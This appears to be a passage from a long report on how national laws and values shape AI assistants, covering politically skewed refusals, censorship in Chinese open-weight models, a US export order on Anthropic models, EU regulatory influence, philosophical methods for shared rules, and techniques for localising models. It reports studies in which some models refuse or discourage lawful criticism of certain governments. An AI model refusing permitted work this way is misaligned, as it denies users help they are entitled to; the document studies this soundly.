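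Concern for the user's safety may be another cause. When models answered that people should not protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. The models probably had no information showing that the requests came from Australia. They may have treated a request for a flyer against the Thai king as coming from someone in Thailand, where distributing it could lead to prison. Such caution might protect a user in Bangkok, but it also denies help to a Thai exile in Brisbane who is breaking no law.

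The study is good evidence that some models give people in free countries less help with criticising certain governments. It is weaker evidence that those governments' laws are the reason, and no evidence that the governments asked for it. The Board wants AI companies to publish the requests they receive from governments and to tell users when a law has influenced a refusal. It points out that social media companies can limit the blocking of a post to the country whose law prohibits it. AI developers could limit a filter in the same way, but it would be harder to limit behaviour the model learned in training.

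### Chinese models abroad

China's content rules apply to chatbots that serve the public in China. But Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models, and anyone abroad can download and run these models. Limits that developers built in to satisfy Chinese regulators can therefore affect users outside those regulators' authority.

How much a Chinese model censors depends on its developer. *R1dacted* (2025) compiled 10,030 politically sensitive prompts and found a strong pattern of censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the same prompts, mostly about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Both companies are subject to Chinese law, so the law apparently does not force developers to train extensive refusals into the weights they publish. A company could instead add a filter to its service in China.

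*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's own online service, requesting comments in Mandarin on 646 sensitive topics. Some requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, apparently because of a filter on the company's servers. Such a filter does not affect people who download the weights. The Oversight Board used DeepSeek's models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off the extra filters there, so the refusals it recorded probably came from the models themselves.

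Refusals are rare across a wide range of subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese between July and September 2025. The refusals were concentrated on sensitive Chinese topics, such as free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from other regions. Some of those refusals may reflect only a lack of information, because the study sometimes counted a model's statement that it did not know the person as a refusal.

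Refusal rates can also understate a model's political influence. The DeepSeek models in the Oversight Board's study almost never declined to give an opinion, but whenever they gave one on whether people should protest against the Chinese authorities, the answer was no. A student in Nairobi would notice a refusal and could look elsewhere, but might take a confident "no" as a neutral judgement.

Anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain an open-weight model to remove such limits. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions on topics censored in China. But this helps only people who know about the limits and choose a retrained version.

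### Control of the developer

The US government promotes American AI abroad. In July 2025, on the same day as the order on ideologically neutral models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which supports the export of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. Its stated aims include the worldwide adoption of American standards and governance models.

OpenAI (2025) made a similar offer to foreign governments in *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*. In coordination with the US government, it would help them build data centres and provide a ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, with an initial goal of ten projects. It called this spreading "democratic AI", and its examples of democratic principles were people's freedom to choose how they use AI, free competition, and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. A government that disagreed with that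 limit on its power might still want the data centre. Its citizens' data would stay in the country, but the model would still come from a company under American law.

The risk of that dependence became clear in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. That model returned on 1 July.

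The order was a letter that required Anthropic to obtain an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this was legally new. The Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology changed hands. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

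The Commerce Department often sends letters like the Anthropic directive to restrict chip sales to particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that no other agencies had reviewed it. The official in charge of export controls told a congressional committee that no such review was required.

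The department relaxed the order for Americans first. On 26 June, it exempted certain "trusted partners", and Anthropic announced that it could supply Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that run critical infrastructure. To have the controls lifted altogether, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the controls if the company does not meet these commitments or if circumstances change.

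According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He was probably referring to security, since none of the conditions Sobhan listed concern what the models tell people about politics or religion. But the conditions also cover future models, and a company that could lose its foreign customers overnight has a strong reason to cooperate if officials later ask for more. Some European lawmakers called this power to cut off foreign customers a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

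Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the United States to regulate AI more strictly than the EU. They were considering rules that spread through markets. Such rules take years to write, and their spread depends on whether companies expect to profit from following them, whereas the export order took effect within hours.

### Imposed values and borrowed rules

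Critics accuse the EU of imposing its values on countries that had no part in choosing them. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) argues that the AI Act could lead to "regulatory imperialism". Guatemalan companies would have to comply with the Act or give up the European market, and those that complied would probably lobby for the same rules at home. Guatemala would then have to spend heavily on legal and technical work, and could fall further behind richer countries.

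Bradford rejects the charge of imperialism, arguing that the EU's influence abroad is largely an unintended result of building its own internal market. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the EU intends to dominate others. But a Guatemalan company faces the same costs whatever European legislators intended, and Guatemalans could not vote for or against those legislators.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that the Brussels effect has turned from a description into a claim that Europe is entitled to set the rules. The paper says Bradford treats companies' compliance as evidence that European values deserve to dominate. This does not fit *Exporting Standards*, where Bradford writes that foreign companies often comply reluctantly because they would otherwise lose the market. But the broader point is sound, because a company's decision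 to comply shows what is profitable, not what its customers or their governments believe is right.

Defenders of borrowing foreign AI laws argue that it saves small states work. Drafting an AI law takes legal and technical experts whom a small government may not have, and a copied law comes with guidance and, eventually, court rulings. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some governments to copy EU rules because they considered the rules well made and consistent with their own goals. Companies that serve both markets would also have only one set of rules to follow.

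This argument is stronger for data protection than for AI. A country that copies the GDPR can learn from more than eight years of European experience, but no one has yet had to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties. If a country had copied the Act in 2024 with its original timetable, those duties would have taken effect there in August 2026, just after the EU postponed its own for lack of standards. Such changes are also hard to follow from outside the EU. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, a guide for non-EU organisations that draws on evidence from four African countries, still gave the old dates for high-risk systems.

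It is hardest to call a foreign law an imposition when a legislature chooses to copy it. Guatemala's congress could copy the duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, leave out the rules for high-risk systems, and repeal the whole law later if it worked badly. It has much less control over a foreign model's tendency to avoid criticising a king, or over an American decision to withdraw the model. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that governments outside the EU take a greater part in its rule-making, but Guatemala could only comment on proposed rules, while Malta, an EU member with about half a million people, can vote on them.

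## Ways to agree on rules without agreeing on values

People who disagree about morals can still share rules, and judges, lawyers and philosophers have worked out at least five ways to do so. Countries can accept a minimum of human rights and decide the rest for themselves. They can look for principles that each side accepts for its own reasons, or settle particular cases without settling the principles. They can also hold a dialogue between their ethical traditions, or strike a bargain.

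Suppose a student lives in a country that jails people for insulting its president. She asks an AI assistant to write a satirical poem about the president's new palace for her to post online. The poem would contain no threats or false accusations. Her brother, who lives in a country without such a law, asks the same assistant for the same poem. The assistant's developer is based in a third country, where satire of any president is legal. The five methods lead to different answers for the student and her brother.

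### Human rights with a margin of appreciation

All 46 member states of the Council of Europe have accepted the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, but a state may restrict it by law for certain purposes, such as protecting morals, if the restriction is "necessary in a democratic society". In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights explained how much leeway this gives each state.

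Richard Handyside, a London publisher, planned to sell *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for pupils, mainly those aged 12 to 18, that included a section on sex. In 1971 the police seized hundreds of copies, and the English courts convicted him under the obscenity laws and had the books destroyed. Handyside argued that the ban could hardly be necessary, since translations circulated freely in most Council of Europe countries.

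The court answered that Europe had no uniform conception of morals. National authorities know their own countries better than an international judge does, so they make the first assessment of what morals require. The court called this room for judgement a margin of appreciation. But it kept the final say on whether a restriction had a legitimate aim and was proportionate to it. It also held that free expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb the State or any sector of the population", though it ruled against Handyside by thirteen votes to one.

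The judges also considered whether morality was a pretext. Handyside claimed that the authorities objected to the book's anti-authoritarian politics. The court noted that the authorities had let a revised edition circulate that kept those passages and even strengthened some of them, which was hard to reconcile with a political motive. The same comparison would help with satire. If the student's government prosecutes crude poems about the president but ignores equally crude poems about the opposition, it is probably not protecting public manners.

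A wide margin can leave little of the right it is supposed to qualify. Judge Mosler, who dissented, was not convinced that the British measures were necessary, and the uncensored book did not come out in Britain until 2014, according to EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook*. The best reply is that the court allows states much less room on political speech than on morals. In *Eon v France* (2013), it ruled against France for convicting a man who had waved a rude placard at President Sarkozy. In *Vedat Şorli v Turkey* (2021), it ruled against Turkey for giving a man a suspended prison sentence over Facebook posts about President Erdoğan that included a caricature, and said that Turkey should change its law on insulting the president.

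If the student lives in a country under this court's jurisdiction, the state may not jail her for the poem. The developer may still refuse to write it, because the Convention binds states and not companies. Her brother's position is simpler because the court stressed in *Handyside* that Article 10 allows states to restrict speech but never obliges them to. One member state's ban therefore doesn't require the others to block anything.

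Most countries that punish satire are outside the court's jurisdiction. The nearest global substitute is the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 experts that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. Its General Comment No. 34 (2011) says that even heads of state may legitimately be criticized, and expresses concern about laws against insulting them. But the committee can hear individual complaints only against states that have accepted that procedure, and it cannot enforce its findings. It also rejects the margin of appreciation for free expression, so Europe's compromise does not apply globally.

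If no court supervises the margin of appreciation, each government judges its own case, though independent national judges can partly fill the gap. Where there are none, the developer may have to decide whether a government's demand is proportionate. It could hand such decisions to an outside panel, as Meta does with the Oversight Board for posts on its platforms. Even if the panel required the company to write the poem, the police could still arrest the student.

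### The dispute over universal rights

In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that cultural differences, geopolitics and a narrow focus on human beings each obstruct a common ethics for AI. He thinks it is not enough to respond to cultural differences by appealing to human rights, which is the usual approach and the one UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics takes. He draws on the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who argues that Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda and that people interpret the same rights in conflicting ways. Coeckelbergh adds that cultures that put the community first may not consider individual rights so important.

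Dignity is no easier to agree on. Coeckelbergh cites a 2025 article in which he, Jon Rueda and others object that people have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. In the satire case, the president can likewise say that ridicule violates his dignity, while the student can say that prison for a joke violates hers.

Some African and Confucian philosophers base ethics on relationships between people. Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition, is often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi argues that AI developers inherited a Western idea of the person as a rational individual, and that Ubuntu shows what this idea misses. In his view, trading in people's data and concentrating power over AI damage the relationships that make people who they are, and individual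 consent would not repair that damage. In *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* (2012), Wong builds an ethics of technology on Confucian ideas, including harmony and the view that social roles form the person.

Neither tradition clearly favours the president. Someone reasoning from Ubuntu might object to mockery because it damages relationships, but might equally object to jailing critics because it cuts the ruler off from the community. Confucian writers have long defended criticism of rulers. In the *Analects*, Confucius advises a disciple to stand up to his lord and not deceive him. The Great Preface to the *Book of Songs*, written about two thousand years ago, says that subjects use poems to criticise their superiors, that the speaker commits no offence, and that the listener should take warning.

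Governments can also invoke culture against their own dissenters. In 1994 Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that Western democracy and individualism did not suit East Asia. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident whom a military government had sentenced to death in 1980, replied in the same magazine that Asia had democratic traditions of its own. Kim, later South Korea's president, cited the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who held that the people matter more than the king. Coeckelbergh, too, warns against using cultural differences as an excuse to give up on a common ethics.

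Kim's reply shows that a government cannot simply speak for its culture, but not that most people in that culture want the same protection for satire as the judges in Strasbourg do. Values vary widely within every country. A reasonable test is whether citizens can dispute the government's account of their culture without punishment. The student's country fails this test on the subject in dispute, because anyone who publicly disagrees about the respect due to the president risks prosecution.

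### Overlapping consensus

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how the citizens of one democracy could share a constitution while disagreeing about God and the purpose of life. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) proposed that they agree only on a "political conception of justice", meaning principles for their main institutions, which everyone could support from within their own beliefs. He gives the example of three people who accept the same principles for different reasons: a believer whose faith teaches toleration, a follower of Kant or Mill who values individual freedom, and someone with no wider theory who thinks that political values normally outweigh others.

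To apply the method, people leave out every claim that depends on a single religion or philosophy. They develop principles from ideas already familiar in their country's public life, then check whether each group could endorse the result on moral grounds. They also have to agree on how to reason about evidence when they apply the principles; Rawls thought agreement on justice was worthless without this.

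For Rawls, an overlapping consensus is stable because each group would keep supporting the principles even if it became dominant. This test answers the objection that such a consensus is only a truce, or modus vivendi, which each side accepts because it cannot win. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed the test. Both thought that a ruler should suppress false doctrine, so toleration between them lasted only while neither could prevail.

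The method is harder to apply between states. Rawls designed it for constitutional democracies, which share a tradition of democratic thought that the world as a whole lacks. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he extended his theory to some non-liberal societies, but with a much shorter list of rights. The list includes freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience, but not the full freedom of speech that liberal democracies protect.

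Even so, people from several traditions could agree that nobody should go to prison for telling a ruler that he has done wrong. A liberal might appeal to freedom, a Confucian to the duty to correct one's superiors, and a Muslim to a well-known saying of the Prophet that praises a just word spoken to an oppressive ruler. The assistant could therefore help the student write a plain complaint about the cost of the palace, and her government would have to tolerate it. People from these traditions would be much less likely to agree about ridicule, so their consensus would not settle whether she may ridicule the president.

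Politicians would probably not pass Rawls's test. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spent four months in prison in 1999 for reciting a poem at a rally. After he became president in 2014, Turkish prosecutors opened thousands of cases against people for insulting him. Someone who has suffered under a speech law may still find such a law useful once in power, so a declaration signed by opposition leaders is weak evidence of a consensus.

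### Incompletely theorised agreement

Rawls hoped that people who disagree about particular cases could agree on abstract principles. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein was more interested in how people who disagree about principles could agree on particular cases. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he points out that people can want to protect an endangered species because they believe nature has rights, because the ecosystem depends on it, or because it might yield a medicine. They can pass a law to protect it without settling which reason is right.

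Sunstein calls such agreements incompletely theorised and distinguishes three kinds. People may share a general principle but disagree about what it requires, as when they all condemn murder but argue about abortion. They may share a mid-level principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination, but disagree about the theory behind it and how to apply it. Or they may agree on the outcome of a particular case and a modest reason for it. Sunstein focuses on this last kind because judges with different philosophies have to decide cases together.

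The judges begin with the case, ask what result they can all accept, and give the least ambitious reason that will support it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) explains that if they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. For later cases, they rely on rules and on analogies with earlier decisions. The seven members of the US Sentencing Commission worked in a similar way. They could not agree on whether punishment should reflect what criminals deserve or deter crime, and they could not rank crimes by seriousness, so they based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had given.

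The losing side gives up less under this method. Sunstein writes that they "lose a decision, but not the world", since nobody has rejected their deepest beliefs and they may win the next case. The method also suits busy people and lets a society change its views gradually. But Sunstein concedes that agreement does not make an outcome good. If past criminal sentences reflected prejudice, guidelines based on their average would too.

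In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased software, to cooperate with those who worry about catastrophes from much more advanced systems. They recommended the method for urgent problems on which disagreements are unlikely to be resolved soon. For example, both groups could support limits on AI-generated disinformation, one to protect today's elections and the other so that societies can respond to later dangers.

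Stix and Maas also warn that people who agree without discussing their reasons cannot tell when the agreement will break down, and that an early deal may end a conversation that would have led to a better one. The worst result is agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement without producing a policy. They suggest keeping to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. By this standard, most principles in AI ethics guidelines are too abstract to help.

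Stix and Maas wrote about groups of researchers, so applying the method to states extends their argument. They do cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of such an agreement, which suggests that states can make them. But governments can end a conference without agreeing on anything, while Sunstein's judges must decide every case before them and share a body of precedent.

The two governments in the satire case disagree about whether the assistant should write the poem, but they could agree on a narrower rule. For instance, the assistant might have to warn a user when publishing a text could be a crime where that user lives. The student's government could support the warning because it promotes obedience to the law, and the developer's government could support it because it lets the student make an informed choice. The rule would leave open what the assistant does after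 the warning. The brother, who faces no penalty at home, could get his poem without a warning.

### Pluralism through dialogue

The philosopher Charles Ess argues that cultures can share a norm and interpret it differently. He calls this *pros hen* pluralism, from the Greek for "towards one". The idea comes from Aristotle, who noticed that a diet, a complexion and a person can be healthy in different senses that all refer to health. *Intercultural Information Ethics* (Capurro, 2008) reports that Ess looked for a similar structure in Eastern and Western ideas about privacy.

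Capurro reports research on how those ideas have changed in China. The common word for privacy, *yinsi*, used to mean a shameful secret. Since the reforms that began in 1980, it has come to cover any personal information people don't want others to know. Chinese scholars tend to defend privacy because it serves social order, whereas many Europeans consider it valuable in itself. In Ess's view, both groups could still be interpreting the same norm, and two data protection laws could have much in common despite their different justifications.

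In such a dialogue, participants explain what a practice protects in their own tradition. They then ask whether another culture's practice could be a reasonable interpretation of the same norm. Aristotle called the ability to answer this well *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which people acquire through experience with cases. Capurro gives more attention to the experiences that moral norms come from. He sees the dialogue as a kind of translation that never ends, in which good translators let the foreign language change their own.

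The philosopher Kei Hiruta objected that Ess never makes clear which points everyone is supposed to agree on, or how much variation in judgement is acceptable. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to write a rule. The student's government could say that its law is a local interpretation of respect for persons, and her lawyer could say that the law violates it. Appealing to practical wisdom would not settle the dispute, because each side would claim to have it.

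Supporters reply that nobody can specify the common ground in advance. Coeckelbergh thinks people find it through respectful dialogue and should experiment, since AI is new and no culture has a complete answer. This is a good reason to hold the dialogue before writing rules, but dialogue does not replace rules. Molotokienė (2026), in *Intercultural Artificial Intelligence*, defends a universal ethics based on pluralism but accepts that we have no universally accepted, reliable way to resolve disagreements about values. Younas, who wants cultures to create AI ethics together, calls his framework an orientation and offers no single method.

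The form of the dialogue can also favour some participants. Ess relies on Socratic dialogue, which Capurro traces to a Western tradition of direct speech, while Eastern traditions often give more importance to indirect speech. A meeting where everyone is expected to state objections openly may therefore suit a German delegate better than a Thai one.

This difference suggests a compromise on the poem. The assistant could offer the student a fable about a vain peacock with an enormous nest instead of a direct attack on the president. The Great Preface would support this, since it recommends criticising rulers subtly. But an indirect attack may not keep the student out of court. In 2015 a Turkish court trying a doctor who had shared pictures comparing Erdoğan with Gollum, a character in *The Lord of the Rings*, asked experts whether Gollum was evil. Dialogue might make the two governments more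 willing to tolerate a fable, but it would not forbid anything until somebody turned its results into a rule.

### A bargain of mutual interest

Rawls used a treaty between two hostile states as his example of a modus vivendi. Each state wants to pursue its own aims at the other's expense, so they look for terms that neither would gain by breaking and make sure that both know this. Neither has to persuade the other about morals.

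Geopolitics, the second of Coeckelbergh's challenges, may make this approach necessary. He argues that nationalism, war and talk of an AI arms race destroy the trust that moral dialogue requires. Governments also use ethics against their rivals. The United States and the European Union invoke human rights against China, which responds by stressing social stability. Coeckelbergh would prefer a dialogue that includes poorer countries, but he doubts that it will succeed now. His fallback is a "global AI contract", a minimal set of rules that states accept in order to survive and live in peace.

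Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government live in fear of one another and should accept a ruler for their own safety. Coeckelbergh cites the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra, who applies this reasoning to states and argues for a world government. But Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that conflict between states causes less misery than conflict between individuals without a state, because subjects can still work and prosper even though their kings are always ready for war. Rawls agreed with Kant that a world government would become a tyranny or suffer endless civil wars. A treaty on a few dangers is a more modest aim, and Hobbes's argument for cooperation would be stronger if an AI catastrophe threatened everyone.

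A bargain about the poem would probably set different rules inside and outside the country. The student's government wants its law respected at home, and the developer wants to keep its customers there without censoring the rest of the world. They could agree that the assistant will refuse such requests from inside the country, and that the government will not demand refusals elsewhere or arrest the developer's local staff. The student would then be refused, but her brother abroad would get the poem. That would be an improvement for him, since the Oversight Board found that some models were reluctant to criticise certain governments even when the requests came from abroad.

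Bargains are vulnerable to changes in power. Suppose that keeping the deal is worth 3 a year to the president's government, because local businesses rely on the assistant, and that banning the assistant is worth 2. The government will keep the deal. If a domestic competitor then reduces the value of keeping the deal to 1, the government will do better to ban the assistant. The parties can delay this by renegotiating often. Rawls thought that a truce could gradually become a principle, as religious toleration did in Europe after generations had lived under it and come to value it.

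A more basic objection is that a bargain protects only those who have something to offer. The student took no part in the negotiations, and neither the developer nor her government gains much by protecting her. Defenders can reply that the realistic alternative may be a complete ban, which would also deprive her of help with her coursework. That is a reason for her to prefer the deal, but it does not make the deal fair to her.

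### Animals, rivers and Indigenous views

Animals and rivers can't take part in negotiations either. Coeckelbergh's third challenge is that AI ethics is almost entirely about humans, although AI uses energy, produces electronic waste and affects other species. UNESCO's recommendation mentions the flourishing of ecosystems, but he thinks no major framework has built such concerns into its principles. His complaint that the EU's AI Act hardly mentions the environment is a little too strong, since the Act requires many developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use.

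Coeckelbergh wants AI ethics to learn from traditions that see people as part of a wider community. Māori see rivers, mountains and forests as connected with human life, and New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person in 2017. This turned a belief about nature into a rule that people can follow without sharing the belief. Under the law, two guardians act for the river, one nominated by Māori tribes and the other by the government. If a data centre threatened to pollute the river, the guardians would have the authority to object on its behalf.

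In the essay *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), the Indigenous authors Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask whether people should welcome AI into their circle of relationships and accept obligations to it. This goes further than Coeckelbergh's article, which leaves aside the moral status of AI. Other Indigenous groups have concentrated on controlling their own language data and technology. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech recognition for the Māori language and uses a licence that restricts what outsiders can do with its recordings, so that Māori benefit from the results.

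These positions are as hard to reconcile with each other as with European ones. A community that wants to control its recordings needs a property rule, which it can already enforce by contract, whereas an obligation to treat an AI system as kin would require people to agree on what the system is. Many Western philosophers give moral weight to animals and many do not, so the disagreement is not simply between Western and Indigenous people.

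### Which methods produce enforceable rules

A rule about satire is precise enough to enforce if two officials who disagree about satire would still agree on whether someone had broken it.

A bargain can easily meet this standard, because the parties can specify the territory, the type of request and the penalty. An inspector could send test requests from inside and outside the country and count the refusals. An incompletely theorised agreement can be just as precise if it specifies a particular outcome, such as a warning before the poem. If the officials agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", they will disagree about what the phrase means.

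Human rights become precise through decided cases. The judges in *Handyside* disagreed even though they were all applying the same word, "necessary". After later rulings on insults to presidents, a lawyer in Europe can be fairly confident that a prison sentence for the student's poem would violate the Convention. Where no such court has jurisdiction, the same right gives officials much less guidance, and a government can decide for itself what the right requires.

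An overlapping consensus produces principles, which a legislature or court still has to turn into rules. Dialogue can show the people who draft rules that a word such as "respect" or "privacy" means something different to the other side, but it does not produce enforceable rules by itself.

The bargain is the easiest of these rules to check, but it leaves the student without her poem. The duty to warn her is almost as easy to check, and it lets her decide whether to take the risk, as long as the assistant then writes the poem if she still wants it. Her government would also have to accept that condition, and neither a shared principle nor a dialogue can force it to.

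## Adapting one AI system to many jurisdictions

A developer that accepts different rules for different countries has to make one AI system behave differently in each. Methods range from blocking users by location to building a separate model. The choice affects how precisely the system can follow a local rule, who can change its behaviour later, and whether users can tell that anyone has changed it.

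### Five ways to localise

Suppose a country prohibits the promotion of alcohol, and a user there asks an assistant what to serve French guests at dinner.

The simplest response is to block the assistant in that country. A website can usually infer a visitor's country from their device's internet address. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in the spring of 2023, after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and restored access about four weeks later. A block is obvious to users, but it also denies them the uses that the law allows. Some will get around it with a virtual private network, which makes a device appear to be in another country.

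A filter could block an answer that recommends Burgundy, but it could not write a better answer, and a crude filter might also block advice on giving up drinking. Whoever runs the service controls the filter. Users will notice if it returns an error message, as DeepSeek's does, but not if it silently removes a sentence.

Local instructions added to every conversation might tell the model not to recommend alcohol to users in a country that restricts it, and to mention the law. The assistant could then suggest grape juice and explain why. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Fixed "root" rules come first, then OpenAI's own system instructions, then those of businesses that build on the model, and finally those of users. It acknowledges that users may not know what the system and business instructions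 are, or that they exist.

Further training on answers that suit a country changes the model's default behavior, and works well for dialect and style. But the model might also learn to avoid mentioning wine, even in a history of Bordeaux. Because no written instruction causes this, users have no rule to ask to see, and developers can't remove the behavior by deleting a line of text.

The builders of a separate national model can choose everything, including the pretraining text. Swiss public universities released one, Apertus, in September 2025 and documented its training data so that outsiders can check it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has also funded its own models. But *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that only the United States and China can build the most capable models.

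| Option | What it can change | Who controls it | Whether users can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking by location | Access to the service or to one feature | The developer, or a government that orders networks to block it | Almost always |
| Filtering | Which questions and answers get through | Whoever runs the service | Only if the filter leaves a notice |
| Local instructions | Tone, topics, refusals and stated opinions | The developer, or a business that builds on the model | Rarely, unless someone publishes them |
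| Further training | Dialect, habits and opinions on any subject | The developer, or anyone with the skill if the weights are public | Only by comparing answers with another version |
| Separate national model | Everything | The organisation that builds it | They know who built it, but often not what it learned from |

### How closely models match national views

Developers would have less to change if a model already answered Japanese users much as most Japanese people would. Researchers can test this with the Moral Machine's data on crash dilemmas. For *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) wrote 460 such dilemmas and used Google Translate to translate them into 107 languages. They posed each one with the options in both orders, putting 98,440 questions to each of 19 models from 2024 or earlier.

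The dilemmas tested the Moral Machine's six features of victims, such as age and gender. For each feature, the researchers calculated how often a model spared one particular side, such as the young, and compared this share (m) with the share among people (h). The misalignment score is the distance between the two sets of six shares:

misalignment = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²]

A perfect match scores 0, and the worst possible score is √6, or about 2.45. Suppose people spare the young in 70% of dilemmas and the larger group in 80%, while a model always spares both. If the model matches people on the other four features, its score is √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36.

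Only three of the 19 models, all from the Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6. A score of 0.6 corresponds to an error of about 25 percentage points on every feature, if the errors are equal. GPT-4o Mini had the worst score, mainly because it tended to answer every dilemma of a given type the same way, while people's answers were divided.

The match varied by language, but it was no worse in languages with few speakers than in widely spoken ones. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English, 0.68 in Spanish and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Some of this variation may be noise, because when Jin and colleagues tested two of the models on five rewordings of the dilemmas, at least four of the five versions produced the same answer in only 76% of cases.

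The weakest part of the study is how it matches languages to countries. The human data are by country and the models' answers are by language, so the researchers averaged the answers across each country's languages, weighted by number of speakers. Asking a question in Spanish cannot show whether a model distinguishes Mexico from Spain. Many models also refused to choose who should die, so the researchers made them complete a sentence that broke off after "it should save". An ordinary user would often have received a refusal instead.

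Newer models show a clearer gap between languages. The current version of *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 open-weight models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The models had to reason step by step, in six languages, about whether an action was permissible. For one set of dilemmas, speakers of each language had supplied their own judgements, so poor translation could not explain the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' accuracy was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Even on dilemmas written and judged by Chinese speakers, they did slightly better in Russian and English than in Chinese.

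Changing the language changed many of the models' verdicts, but their reasoning varied less and did not shift to match local patterns of moral reasoning. Farid and colleagues analysed the explanations of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and found that arguments from consequences dominated in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty did. The explanations showed little of the emphasis on harmony that earlier research had found among Chinese speakers. These findings are tentative because another AI model classified the explanations and an expert checked only 40 of them. The low score in Hindi may also reflect a poor command of the language more than foreign values. In either case, a developer cannot assume that translating an assistant will adapt its moral judgements.

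### Steering a model with simulated personas

A business that runs an open-weight model can adjust the model's answers without training it. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called DISCA, which treats a country like a small survey panel and needs only the scores that a model assigns to the possible answers. Suppose a dilemma forces a choice between saving a child and saving an elderly man, and the model's score for saving the child is 1.2 higher. DISCA would adjust this gap in five steps (the gaps and weights in this example are invented, except where they follow from the method's settings).

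1. The researchers write four descriptions, or personas, in the country's language, based on the World Values Survey. Three represent younger, middle-aged and older people, and one represents the whole country.
2. The model scores the dilemma as each persona, with the options in both orders. If the gaps are 0.9, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.6, their average is 0.5.
3. The program blends this average with the model's original gap. If the personas get 80% of the weight, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.64.
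4. The program looks for a small adjustment that no persona strongly opposes, counting a loss to one persona more heavily than an equal gain to another. It searches twice and keeps less of the adjustment the more the two results differ. If the searches suggest 0.1 and 0.3, it keeps a fraction e^(−0.2²/0.04), or 37%, of their average of 0.2. This adds 0.07 and brings the gap to 0.71.
5. After 50 dilemmas, the program starts to mix in a running average of its earlier results for the country. By the 310th and last dilemma, this average has 93% of the weight. If it stands at 0.3, the final gap is 0.93 × 0.3 + 0.07 × 0.71 = 0.33.

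With a standard conversion from gaps to probabilities, the model's chance of saving the child falls from 77% to 58%.

The idea behind the method is that a program should move a model less when the personas disagree. If each persona's gap is the country's true gap plus random error, the best fraction of the correction to apply is

s² ÷ (s² + v/N)

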